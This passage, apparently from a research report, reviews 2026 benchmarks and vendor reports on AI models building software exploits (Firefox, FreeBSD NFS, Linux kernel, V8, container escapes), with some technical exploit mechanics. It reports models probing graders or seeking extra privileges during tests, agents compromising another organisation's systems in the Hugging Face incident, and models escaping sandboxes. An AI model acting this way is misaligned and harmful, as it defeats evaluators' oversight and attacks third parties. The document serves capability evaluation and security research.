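In the system card, its technical report on the model, Anthropic describes 50 groups of crashes with five attempts at each, or 250 attempts in all. The original experiment had about 350 attempts with varied hints, so the famous "2" and "181" come from slightly different tests. But Anthropic also ran its older models through the new version. Two online commentaries, *Firefox 147* and *Has Mythos just broken the deal that kept the internet safe*, give the percentages from its chart. If every model had 250 attempts, they convert to these counts:

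| Model | Working exploit | Register control only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 239 |
| Opus 4.6 | 2 | 36 | 212 |
| Mythos Preview | 181 | 29 | 40 |

The two stronger models differ most in how often they completed an exploit once they had register control. Opus 4.6 got at least that far in 38 attempts and completed the exploit in two of them, about one in 20. Mythos Preview got at least that far in 210 attempts and completed the exploit in 181, about six in seven.

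As in the Opus 4.6 experiment, the target lacked the browser's process sandbox and its other extra layers of protection. In a real browser, the sandbox would have contained all 181 exploits. Carlini and colleagues mention the missing protections only in a footnote. They write in their section on zero-days that all the exploits they discuss ran with "all defenses enabled", but that can't apply to the Firefox test.

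### Two flaws behind most of the exploits

Anthropic found that almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two flaws, even when the model was instructed to start from a different crash. The count is therefore mainly evidence that Mythos Preview could recognise two convenient flaws and exploit them reliably.

Anthropic then repeated the test without crashes from those two flaws. *Firefox 147* puts Mythos Preview's success rate in this version at 85.2 per cent, counting attempts that ended in register control. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), a hostile post on a security blog, says the rate of full success fell to 4.4 per cent. If both readings of the chart are right, Mythos Preview finished about one in 20 of the exploits it had begun, the same share as Opus 4.6 did when the two easiest flaws were still available.

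That is a big qualification, though it doesn't cancel the result. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview used four different flaws to run code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and that one unreliably. Real attackers also choose the most convenient flaw they have, so picking the right two out of 50 groups of crashes is useful. Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed those two flaws. From a few transcripts, Anthropic guessed that the model had recognised them as promising, failed to turn them into primitives, and so spent less effort on the others.

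An attacker building a full exploit chain needs a flaw at every security boundary and can't always choose one that is easy to exploit. The number of flaws the model could use in one engine, four, is therefore better evidence of its ability to build a chain than its 181 successes. Its low success rate on the remaining flaws suggests it could still fail at some boundaries.

### Ten hijacks among 7,000 entry points

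Anthropic also regularly runs its models on about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. It runs each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, where outside data enters a program. Carlini and colleagues grade the worst crash from each run on five tiers. Tier 1 is a basic crash, and tier 5 is a complete hijack, in which the attacker decides which instructions the program executes next.

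Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and full hijacks of ten fully patched programs.

The model had to find the flaws itself in this test, so the results reflect both discovery and exploitation. Still, Mythos Preview caused only a little over twice as many low-tier crashes as the older models, while it achieved ten top-tier hijacks and they achieved none. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because if Opus 4.6 had been just as good at hijacking programs, Mythos Preview would have achieved all ten hijacks only about one time in 1,000. A prediction based on the number of low-tier crashes would have been far too low. Hijacks were rare, at about one for every 700 entry points.

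### A remote exploit for FreeBSD

The best-documented exploit of a newly found flaw was against FreeBSD's server for NFS, a protocol for sharing files over a network. The flaw was 17 years old and let anyone who could reach the server take full control of the machine without logging in. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found the flaw after scanning hundreds of files for several hours, and wrote the exploit with no human involvement after the first request.

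For a remote kernel flaw, this one was unusually easy to exploit. All the system's defences were on, as Carlini and colleagues say, but the important ones didn't cover the vulnerable code. The server copied part of a login message into a block of memory that was too small, so an attacker could overwrite up to 304 bytes past its end. Kernels normally protect such blocks with a stack canary, a secret value that the program checks for damage before carrying on. But FreeBSD's compiler settings added canaries only to functions that stored arrays of characters, and the programmers had declared this block as an array of numbers. FreeBSD also didn't randomise the kernel's address, so the attacker didn't need an information leak to find it.

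The server ignored the dangerous message unless it carried an identifier that depended on details of the machine, so the model found a way to make the server reveal most of those details. The attack's sequence of reused code fragments was also more than 1,000 bytes long, five times the space available, so the model split the attack across six requests.

Trying to exploit the flaw showed that a canary did not make it unexploitable. Carlini and colleagues say they might have expected the canary to do so if they had only read the source code.

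flyingpenguin objects that none of this required a new model. Three days after FreeBSD announced the repair, the security company Calif.io had two working exploits for the same flaw, which Opus 4.6 had written in about four hours. Eight freely downloadable models tested by another company, AISLE, all detected the flaw. The faulty code also had a sibling in another project whose developers had fixed the mistake in 2007, so the blog concludes that Mythos Preview merely retrieved the answer from its training data.

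The last objection is a guess about what the model remembered, and it concerns discovery more than exploitation. The AISLE result also illustrates the gap between the two, since one of the eight models gave the flaw a nearly maximal severity score and then said it could not be exploited. The Calif.io result is the strongest of the three objections because it shows that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, could exploit this flaw. Carlini and colleagues reply that Opus 4.6 needed human guidance and Mythos Preview did not. Opus 4.6 also started from a public advisory.

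Carlini told the blog by email that he had built one harness for finding flaws and another for exploiting them, both originally for Linux, and adapted them to FreeBSD. Mythos Preview used the first harness to find the flaw, which it ranked as the most severe. Carlini then pointed the model at the second, where it wrote the exploit by itself. He said the achievement he wanted to show was the exploit rather than the detection. This supports the claim that the model did the technical work, but a person chose the target and started the second stage, so there was slightly more human involvement than "no human was involved" suggests. The case is good evidence that one system could go from source code to a remote kernel exploit almost unaided, but it does little to show that the system could defeat modern mitigations.

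### Linux from outside and from inside

Mythos Preview's remote attacks failed on Linux, which has the defences that were missing in FreeBSD. The model found several flaws that let an attacker write outside the proper block of memory, many of them over a network. After several thousand scans of the kernel's code, it had not turned any of the remote flaws into an exploit, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layered defences. A working remote Linux exploit did not come until October 2026.

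Anthropic's *ANT-2026-14WRNADB · torvalds/linux*, since made public, describes one such find, which closely resembles a flaw that o3, a much weaker model, found in 2025. Both are use-after-free flaws in ksmbd that involve the same logoff race between two connections, but in this one the server releases a record about a shared folder instead of one about the user. By the spring of 2026, AI systems had been finding this kind of remote flaw for a year, but no one had published an exploit that an AI system had built from one.

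The failure to exploit the remote flaws is stronger evidence of inability than the absence of exploits in 2025, because the testers were skilled and the model had proper tools. It still isn't proof, because nobody knows whether those flaws were exploitable, and the "several thousand" figure counts scans of the code, not exploit attempts.

The model did well against the same kernel once it could run code on the machine. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen exploits that chained two, three or sometimes four flaws to gain full control from an ordinary user account. In one, the first flaw revealed where the kernel was in memory, the second let the model read an important data structure, and the third let it write to a block of memory that the kernel had already released. A browser chain also requires linking flaws in this way, but here all the flaws were in one program and the attacker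 could already run code on the machine.

The team also gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws (n-days) reported in 2024 and 2025, and it picked 40 that looked exploitable. It then tried to build an exploit from each, adding other flaws where necessary, and succeeded in more than half. One exploit started from a flaw that could change single bits in a limited stretch of memory. It took half a day and cost less than $1,000. Another combined a flaw that let a program read one byte from a freed block of memory with a second known flaw, and cost less than $2,000.

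The second exploit better demonstrates the model's skill. A Linux mitigation blocked the model from reading most of the kernel memory it needed, so it looked for places the mitigation did not cover. It found the missing address in temporary data the kernel was keeping for the model's own request. In other cases, published accounts of old flaws may have helped. The model referred to existing walkthroughs in a few of them, including one involving a well-known flaw from 2024. Both documented exploits required a network-administration privilege that most well-secured machines deny to ordinary users.

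Based on these results, Carlini and colleagues think defences that only make exploitation tedious will lose much of their value, because tedium doesn't stop a model. They expect hard barriers to keep their value. Oddly, they give KASLR as an example of a hard barrier, even though their own chains used leaks to defeat it and Cook had classed randomisation as a defence that a leak defeats.

### Flaws that led nowhere

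Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the program that keeps customers' virtual computers apart on a shared machine. The flaw let a hostile customer write out of bounds in the host process's memory. The model could crash the host process but could not build a working exploit.

Carlini and colleagues did not name the program, but it was probably Firecracker, which Amazon develops. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, later thanked Anthropic for reporting a flaw that fits the description in a Firecracker feature that is off by default. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5747* says that an attacker could crash the Firecracker process and might run code on the host under specific conditions, such as a custom kernel in the virtual machine. If this is the same flaw, the model failed partly because the flaw itself was hard to exploit.

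The oldest flaws it found were no more useful to an attacker who wanted control. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, lets a remote attacker crash a machine. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg lets an attacker write a few bytes out of bounds, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. Both flaws had survived many years of review and testing, so finding them was impressive.

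Outside testers checked whether an early version of the model could break out of a sandbox. According to Anthropic, it was very good at escaping through known flaws and configuration mistakes. In a harder test, against a properly configured sandbox with current patches, it found no new exploit. The testers added that the model was still improving as they let it use more tokens, so a higher token limit might have changed the result.

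### Browser chains built with human help

Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in every major browser. For several browsers, they report, it found ways to read and write memory and combined them into a JIT heap spray without human help. A browser's just-in-time (JIT) compiler turns scripts into machine code as they run, and a heap spray fills memory with many copies of the attacker's data so that a misdirected access is likely to hit one. Of their claims, the one about browsers matters most to the question of full chains but has the least public evidence.

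The researchers then "worked with Mythos Preview" to make these first exploits more severe. In one case they extended an exploit so that a malicious website could read data belonging to another site, such as the visitor's bank. In another they built a full chain, even by the strictest definition, by adding a sandbox escape and a local privilege escalation, so that a web page let the attacker write directly to the operating system's kernel.

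By contrast, the introduction to the same report says that Mythos Preview "wrote" a browser exploit that linked four flaws and escaped two sandboxes, and doesn't mention any help. A later passage lists a browser sandbox escape among the exploits the model wrote autonomously. These passages may describe different exploits, or they may be looser summaries of the same work.

"Worked with" could mean anything from typing "now escape the sandbox" to designing the escape. If the people only gave the instruction, the model had nearly all the necessary skill, but if they designed the escape, the chain is evidence of what a team of experts can do with a very good assistant. The two cases would fall at different levels on Lbath and colleagues' autonomy scale and on different sides of OpenAI's threshold for Critical capability, which requires exploits without human intervention. The safest reading is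 that by April 2026 a model and a group of specialists could build a full browser chain together, and the model alone could build at least the first stage.

### Evidence behind hashes

When the report came out, developers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had found. Publishing details of the rest would have helped attackers, so Carlini and colleagues published hashes of documents about them instead. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from it, but anyone who later receives the file can check that it produces the same hash. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

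A hash is weak evidence until someone opens the file behind it. It proves that Anthropic had some file on 7 April and cannot swap it for a better one, but not that the file contains a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues say the files could be empty.

The appendix lists 15 hashes, two of them for browser exploit chains. The deadline passed on 20 August for any flaw that Anthropic had reported by the day of publication. The report still shows all 15 only as hashes, and it lists no edits after 9 April.

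Anthropic has published many other findings on a separate dashboard. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws. Some public entries look like cases in the April report, including a local attack on FreeBSD, the Firecracker flaw and a way around certificate checks in a cryptography library. But the dashboard uses a longer type of hash and a different kind of document, so an entry there doesn't reveal the document behind a hash in the report. None of the public entries is a browser exploit chain.

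One entry does support the claims about local Linux attacks. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-1BCAFJCC · torvalds/linux*, which the company opened on 17 August, describes a use-after-free bug and an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of a pre-release version of Ubuntu Linux with its standard hardening. The researcher who reported the bug told the kernel developers that he had relied on a language model for the exploit and had checked only that it worked. The entry credits "Claude" but does not specify which model.

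The hash for the Ubuntu exploit is weaker evidence of timing than it seems. The entry dates the commitment to 24 March, but the hashed text includes a timestamp from 14 May, so Anthropic can't have calculated this hash in March. Anthropic explains on the dashboard that the listed dates come from its own records and may be earlier than the hashes. The hashed text also doesn't include a fingerprint of the exploit file. In another entry, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M8R2AWBV · torvalds/linux* (2026), the commitment comes two months after the repair. The kernel developers' response is better evidence of timing for the Ubuntu exploit, because they were able to judge whether the report was valid. According to the entry, they acknowledged it on 23 March and released a repair on 11 April.

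Two outside results support parts of this account, though neither tests a browser chain. The security company Qualys got access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's programme and used it to look for a particular kind of race condition in Linux. Callahan's *RefluXFS* reports that the model found a nine-year-old flaw in one of the kernel's file systems and produced a "proof-of-concept", meaning a working local exploit. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

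Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) complained that Anthropic had shown the public only "a highlight reel". Carlini and colleagues had reported that human reviewers agreed with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 cases, but had not reported how often the model raised false alarms. The dashboard now includes much of the missing information. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models and judged 94.2 per cent of them real, although some of those were flaws that developers were unlikely to fix. There is no similar count for browser exploits, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how many attempts to build a chain failed for each one that worked.

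### Mozilla's 271 bugs

Mozilla also had early access to Mythos Preview, and its account is the most detailed from any organisation that received the model's reports. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 bugs that the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It fixed 423 security bugs from all sources that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March 2026.

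Mozilla credits both better models and better harnesses for the increase from the 22 vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 found in two weeks to these 271 bugs. By then it was running its own harness on many machines at once and had tuned it with the engineers who received the reports, so the two counts don't measure the model's improvement alone. The 2-to-181 comparison isolates that improvement much better, because the starting flaws and the task stayed almost the same.

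Mozilla made 12 of the bug reports public early to show what the AI had found. Two of them, one in the JavaScript engine and one in the privileged process outside the sandbox, describe a way to pass off a false object as a real one, which was also the second primitive in Opus 4.6's Firefox exploit. Several more were possible sandbox escapes. When the model tested an escape, Mozilla let it rewrite any Firefox code that ran only inside the sandbox, to imitate an attacker who had already taken over the sandboxed process. Mozilla's search and Anthropic's engine test therefore covered the two halves of a Firefox chain separately. A model that can do each half is more likely to be able to build the full chain, but neither test required it to join them.

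Mozilla learned as much from the AI system's failed attempts. Human researchers had earlier escaped the sandbox by tampering with the templates from which JavaScript objects in the privileged process inherit their behaviour. Mozilla responded by freezing those templates by default, and it later saw in its logs that the AI system had tried this route many times and failed each time because of the change. The freeze stopped a persistent model as well as it would have stopped a person. It is a deterministic protection in Cook's sense, with no secret to leak.

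### The price of a bug and the price of a chain

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) take the results seriously in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* but object to how people count them. They use "bugonomics" to mean the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. In their view, a suspected flaw, a confirmed flaw, a demonstration of harm and a working exploit chain are different products with different prices, though people often call them all "bugs" in public debate.

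In 2024 one exploit buyer reportedly offered up to $3 million for a Chrome attack and up to $3.5 million for one on Safari. The buyer was paying for secrecy and for reliability on the target's real devices, as well as for the flaws. Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI makes suspected flaws very cheap but does not bring the price of such an exploit chain down to the cost of running a model.

Their cost model shows why. They calculate the cost of a confirmed flaw by dividing the total cost of searching and checking by the number of reports that turn out to be real. For an exploitable flaw, they add the cost of proving harm to that total and divide by the smaller number of flaws that prove exploitable. In a hypothetical example, if searching and checking cost $20,000 and produced 40 confirmed flaws, each would cost $500. If testing those flaws for exploitability cost another $20,000 and only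 four proved exploitable, each of the four would cost $10,000.

Anthropic's run that found the old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that it was one of about 1,000 runs that together cost nearly $20,000. The prices Anthropic gives for the two Linux exploits, under $1,000 and under $2,000, leave out the failed attempts on other flaws and the several days the team spent checking and writing up the results.

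The critique is right that the largest numbers count flaws rather than exploits. These are Mozilla's 271 bugs and the more than 10,000 serious flaws that, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and its partners had found by late May. Anthropic also agrees with Pesoli and colleagues that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now limits progress more than finding them does.

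The argument is weaker against the rest of the April evidence. Cheng and colleagues wrote in May that Anthropic had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into primitives and combine those into complete attacks, and the Firefox comparison counts working exploits. Pesoli and colleagues' distinctions still apply to those exploits, since one that works in a test program without a sandbox is far from a product that anyone would buy for $3 million. The browser chain that reached the kernel would be much closer, but its price would depend on its reliability, which Anthropic has not published.

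## Tests that start from a known flaw, May to November 2026

Almost all of Mythos Preview's 181 Firefox exploits used the same two flaws, so that total doesn't show how often the model would succeed with a flaw someone else picked. In May 2026, two groups of researchers published tests that measure this directly. Each test gives a model many public flaws, one at a time, and counts how many it exploits.

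### ExploitBench and its 16 capabilities

ExploitBench, by Lee and Brumley, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets the patch, V8's source code from just before the patch, a short description, and tools for building and debugging V8. It has up to 300 turns, and in each turn it reasons and uses its tools. Lee and Brumley counted three runs per flaw for each model and kept V8's sandbox on, as it is in Chrome.

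ExploitBench checks for 16 separate capabilities in five tiers, while most tests of exploitation record only success or failure. Tier 1 is the highest, unlike in Anthropic's crash ladder from April, where a complete hijack was tier 5. For five of the nine models, the table gives the number of flaws on which at least one of the three runs reached each stage.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
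|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 5: run the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 41 |
| Tier 4: trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 16 |
| Tier 3: build a primitive inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Tier 2: leak an address or reach memory outside that sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tier 1: redirect the processor | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tier 1: run chosen code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

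Grading is automatic, with no human or AI judge. For most primitives, the exploit must read or change hidden random values in three rounds, with memory rearranged each time. To prove code execution, it must give the program's main thread a random new name, which no ordinary script can do.

Lee and Brumley also closed several ways to cheat. The model could change its own copy of V8, but the grader used unmodified copies. Scripts could not read files, which might have revealed the random values, and could not exit with a code that looked like a crash. Printing the right answer earned no credit, because the results travelled through a separate channel. A later audit found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, and none earned credit for it. In 19 other cases, a model had tried to inspect the grader or gain extra rights on the test machine.

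All nine models triggered some of the flaws, though Haiku 4.5 triggered only five. Five of the eight publicly available models also built primitives inside V8's sandbox, for three to 16 flaws each. GPT-5.5 was the only public model to get past the sandbox in the main test, and it did not go on to run its own code. Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws.

In a second version of the test, the harness sent reminders during a run, for example when a model stopped early. Mythos Preview succeeded on 16 flaws with reminders and 18 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Cheng and colleagues count 21 flaws across both versions, so it exploited 13 in both, five only without reminders and three only with them. More runs would probably have added a few more flaws. GPT-5.5 also ran its own code when it used OpenAI's Codex harness, on one flaw according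 to Lee and Brumley and on two according to Cheng and colleagues.

V8's sandbox was still the biggest obstacle for Mythos Preview. By Lee and Brumley's counts, the model built primitives inside the sandbox for 35 flaws, reached tier 2 with 21 of them (60 per cent), and ran its own code on 18 of those 21. They write that it went from tier 3 to tier 2 almost every time, but this describes only the flaws on which it did reach tier 2.

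For the public models, success in the early stages did little to predict success in the later ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro built primitives inside the sandbox for more flaws than GPT-5.5 did, but never escaped it. Mythos Preview was only somewhat better than the other models at triggering flaws, yet it was the only one that regularly ran its own code.

Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 V8 flaws, but this 44 per cent success rate can't be applied to all V8 flaws. The 41 came from a public list called the V8 Exploit Tracker, so they were probably more useful to an attacker than a typical new find. The model also had the patch.

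The two accounts differ on who ran the test. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say the company ran all the Claude models and gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic had no involvement in the measurements. The discrepancy is less worrying because the exploits were graded automatically rather than by a person.

### ExploitGym and the effect of mitigations

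*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of software but recorded less about partial progress. Its 898 tasks cover 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model gets a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It then has two hours to run code with rights it shouldn't have and use those rights to fetch a secret.

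A model can fetch the secret by exploiting a different flaw, so Wang and colleagues used AI judges to check whether each exploit had used the assigned one. They tested the judges against human labels for 58 of the exploits. A judge based on GPT-5.5 matched all 58 labels, and one based on Opus 4.6 matched 56. In the other two cases, the Opus 4.6 judge credited a model with using the assigned flaw when it had used another. Only that judge checked the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 runs, so their totals may be slightly too high.

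The baseline runs had the main mitigations off, including address randomisation and V8's sandbox. Wang and colleagues then turned them on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Assigned flaw, mitigations off | Any flaw, mitigations off | Assigned flaw, mitigations on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
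| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Each success in the first column is a different flaw, so Mythos Preview's 157 successes are much better evidence of breadth than its 181 Firefox exploits. Opus 4.6 exploited 15 flaws, so the big gap between the two models wasn't limited to Firefox.

Mitigations stopped most of the exploits. With them on, Mythos Preview repeated 25 of its 107 successes against ordinary programs, 17 of 38 against V8 and three of 12 against the kernel. GPT-5.5 did better against the kernel, repeating eight of 22. The counts with mitigations on are probably a little low, because models were not retested on tasks they had failed in the baseline. But the four weakest models failed every task they had solved in the baseline, so their baseline scores were poor evidence that they could attack software as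 people use it.

GPT-5.4's attack on one V8 flaw shows the same pattern. The input it received crashed only a version of V8 built for debugging and caused a harmless error in the normal version. The model worked out which feature of the input mattered, changed it to get an out-of-bounds read, and eventually ran its own code. As Dullien's examples would suggest, a crash that looked useless led to an exploit. The attack failed with the mitigations on.

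Mythos Preview's 45 successes are 5 per cent of the 898 tasks, but its success rate on exploitable flaws may be higher. Many of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and no one has a working exploit for every task. The time limit also held the model back. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about 30 minutes, at roughly 15 exploits, but Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours.

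The success rate depends heavily on the choice of flaws and conditions. With V8's sandbox on, Mythos Preview exploited 9 per cent of ExploitGym's V8 flaws and 44 per cent of ExploitBench's. In ExploitBench, the model had the patch, three attempts and a different budget, and the flaws were probably easier to exploit. Neither figure is the probability that the model could exploit the next flaw it finds.

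Models also failed for reasons other than lack of skill. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often stopped early after classifying a flaw as unexploitable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. The companies' safety filters were off in the main runs. With OpenAI's usual filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit.

Finding flaws was hard to separate completely from exploiting them. In 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 successes and 90 of GPT-5.5's 210, the model used a flaw other than the one it was given. Usually it had found a more convenient flaw nearby. Sometimes it rejected the assigned flaw as useless and searched for another, occasionally with a fuzzer. Some of the substitutes may have been known flaws recalled from training, since the tasks use old versions of software. Even so, a system that is good at finding flaws can replace the assigned flaw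 with a more useful one, which gives some support to the idea that skill at discovery helps with exploitation.

### Newer models and remembered answers

Scores on ExploitGym rose quickly over the next few months. In May, Mythos Preview had 157 successes, a score of 17.5 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports 42.4 per cent for that model, compared with 30.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, 30.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 22.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5. The comparison with May is rough because the newer models may have had more time or different harnesses.

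On ExploitBench, Astra scored 100 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5 per cent and Opus 5 70 per cent. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the score combines the capabilities a model demonstrated over five attempts at each flaw. A perfect score should therefore mean that Astra ran its own code at least once for every flaw. Sol's score isn't the share of flaws for which it did so, because models also get credit for lower tiers.

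Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, because the flaws are public and people have published explanations and exploits for some of them. Lee and Brumley's changing memory layouts prevent a model from copying an old address, but not from reusing a method from its training data. In at least one case, Mythos Preview clearly did more than repeat a published exploit. It built an almost perfectly reliable exploit for a flaw whose public exploits depended on chance. Lee had once discussed the plan Mythos Preview used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had rejected it as too complex.

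Concern about this led OpenAI to build a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently, which it dates to June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on the new test and Sol scored 5.5 per cent. Astra's score on the older flaws was therefore a poor guide to its performance on new ones.

Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the two tests seem to use different scoring rules. OpenAI describes the new results as code-execution rates, and 39 per cent of 20 flaws is 7.8, so the figure is probably an average over repeated attempts. If every attempt had a 39 per cent chance, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 92 per cent of the time, so the scoring rule could account for much of Astra's drop. It explains less of Sol's, since five attempts at 5.5 per cent would succeed at least once only about 25 per cent of the time, although Sol's older score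 also includes credit for lower tiers. The newer flaws may also have been harder.

During this test, Astra found two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain. A test that supplies a flaw can therefore also end up measuring discovery, as ExploitGym did when models switched to other flaws.

Cheating also became a more serious problem. OpenAI says that in the Hugging Face incident, agents taking the ExploitGym test had compromised another organisation's systems. It later gave models very hard ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment that contained tempting targets. Without its production safeguards, Sol went after those targets in about half the tests, while Astra never did. A model that steals an answer this way shows some hacking ability but doesn't show that it can exploit the assigned flaw.

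*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models with less help, giving them patches but no triggering input. From 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced 14 crashes and eight exploits, while the next-best model, Opus 4.8, produced 11 crashes and two exploits. The exploits ran in a separate engine shell rather than the whole browser. The paper also tested the models on 21 Windows kernel patches, published without source code after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 18 of the flaws and used eight to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary account. Opus 4.8 produced 15 crashes and no exploits. The models are unlikely to have relied on recalling published exploits for the Windows results, because the patches came out after their training data ended. In both tests,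 the two models were much closer in their ability to trigger a flaw than in their ability to exploit one.

### Weaker models that find flaws

A discovery is weaker evidence of exploit skill if models that are poor at exploitation can also find useful flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested this in October in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* They used 24 combinations of model and agent software to search one real program, a gateway that passes requests to AI models, for flaws not yet made public. After removing duplicates and reviewing the reports, they counted 265 security flaws.

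Cheap models did well, with GPT-5.6 Luna finding an average of 105.5 confirmed flaws per run at $0.11 each, compared with 86.5 at $1.25 each for GPT-5.5. The best combination found 60.4 per cent of the 265 flaws over two runs, and 14.3 per cent of the flaws turned up in only one model's results.

Three of the models also took part in ExploitGym, which makes a rough comparison possible:

| Model | Confirmed flaws found per run | Share of security reports not confirmed | ExploitGym successes, mitigations off |
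|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 6.5% | 120 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.5 | 28.4% | 4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 65.0 | 20.3% | 15 |

GLM-5.1 found 83 per cent as many flaws as GPT-5.5 but built only one-thirtieth as many exploits. Its reports were less reliable, but the confirmed flaws alone would have given an outsider little reason to suspect such a large difference in exploitation.

A detailed prompt narrowed the gap between GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5. With a minimal prompt, GLM-5.1 found 30.5 flaws per run and GPT-5.5 found 80. With a prompt that listed types of flaw and explained how to avoid false reports, they found 71.5 and 86.5. Galea Curmi and Wilde also supplied maps of how the program's functions call each other, but adding the main version to the detailed prompt helped only Gemma-4-31B, the smallest of the four models they tested. The number of flaws a model finds may therefore depend heavily on the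 person who wrote its prompt.

The study can't show that GLM-5.1 would do nearly as well as GPT-5.5 at finding flaws in a browser. The gateway is written in TypeScript, which handles memory automatically, and the most common flaws let a user get around a rule or make the server contact the wrong address. Finding one takes little of the knowledge of memory that a V8 exploit requires.

In a small additional test that did use C and C++, Galea Curmi and Wilde gave four models 21 files with known flaws. With the basic harness, the low-cost Composer-2.5 found 17, GPT-5.5 found 14, GLM-5.1 found 8 and Gemma-4-31B found 4. The flaws were public, and the models didn't have to choose the file. The result still suggests that a cheaper model can match an expensive one at spotting this kind of mistake, though GLM-5.1 fell further behind than it had on the gateway.

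In the earlier example with invented numbers, suppose better harnesses and cheaper models raise the chance of a find from 0.45 to 0.8 among systems that can't build chains, while it stays at 0.9 among those that can. The likelihood ratio then falls from 2 to about 1.1, and a reader who started at 10 per cent should move to only about 11 per cent after a find, instead of 18.

### Telling the model what the flaw is

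Researchers can also separate finding from exploiting by giving a model the same task twice, with and without a hint about the flaw. If the hint helps a lot, discovery was holding the model back. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) used this method with containers, which isolate programs that share one operating system kernel. Developers often run AI agents in them. Each of the 18 tasks included a known weakness, and the agent had to break out of the container and read a file on the host machine.

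Without hints, GPT-5 succeeded in 50 per cent of attempts and Opus 4.5 in 49 per cent. Hints made both models much faster at the start, but the results diverged after about 100,000 tokens. Hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5's.

Opus 4.5 could evidently exploit some weaknesses that it had failed to find. GPT-5's result is harder to explain. It may have found most of the weaknesses anyway and then struggled to exploit them. Marchand and colleagues suspect that a hint made it narrow its search too early and miss useful facts about its surroundings. Either way, the two models had the same overall score but fell short in different ways, so a combined test of finding and exploiting couldn't show which skill each one lacked.

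The experiment can't settle the question for newer models, because the tasks soon became too easy. Mythos Preview solved each of the 18 tasks at least once without hints, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt instead of 2.5 million. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the test environment had stopped responding, which Marchand and colleagues attribute to the model's own exploits. A useful repeat would need much harder tasks. Even then, a container escape would be only indirect evidence about browsers, because an agent inside a container has a command shell and often administrator rights, far more access than a compromised renderer has.

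### Control of V8 and the outer sandbox

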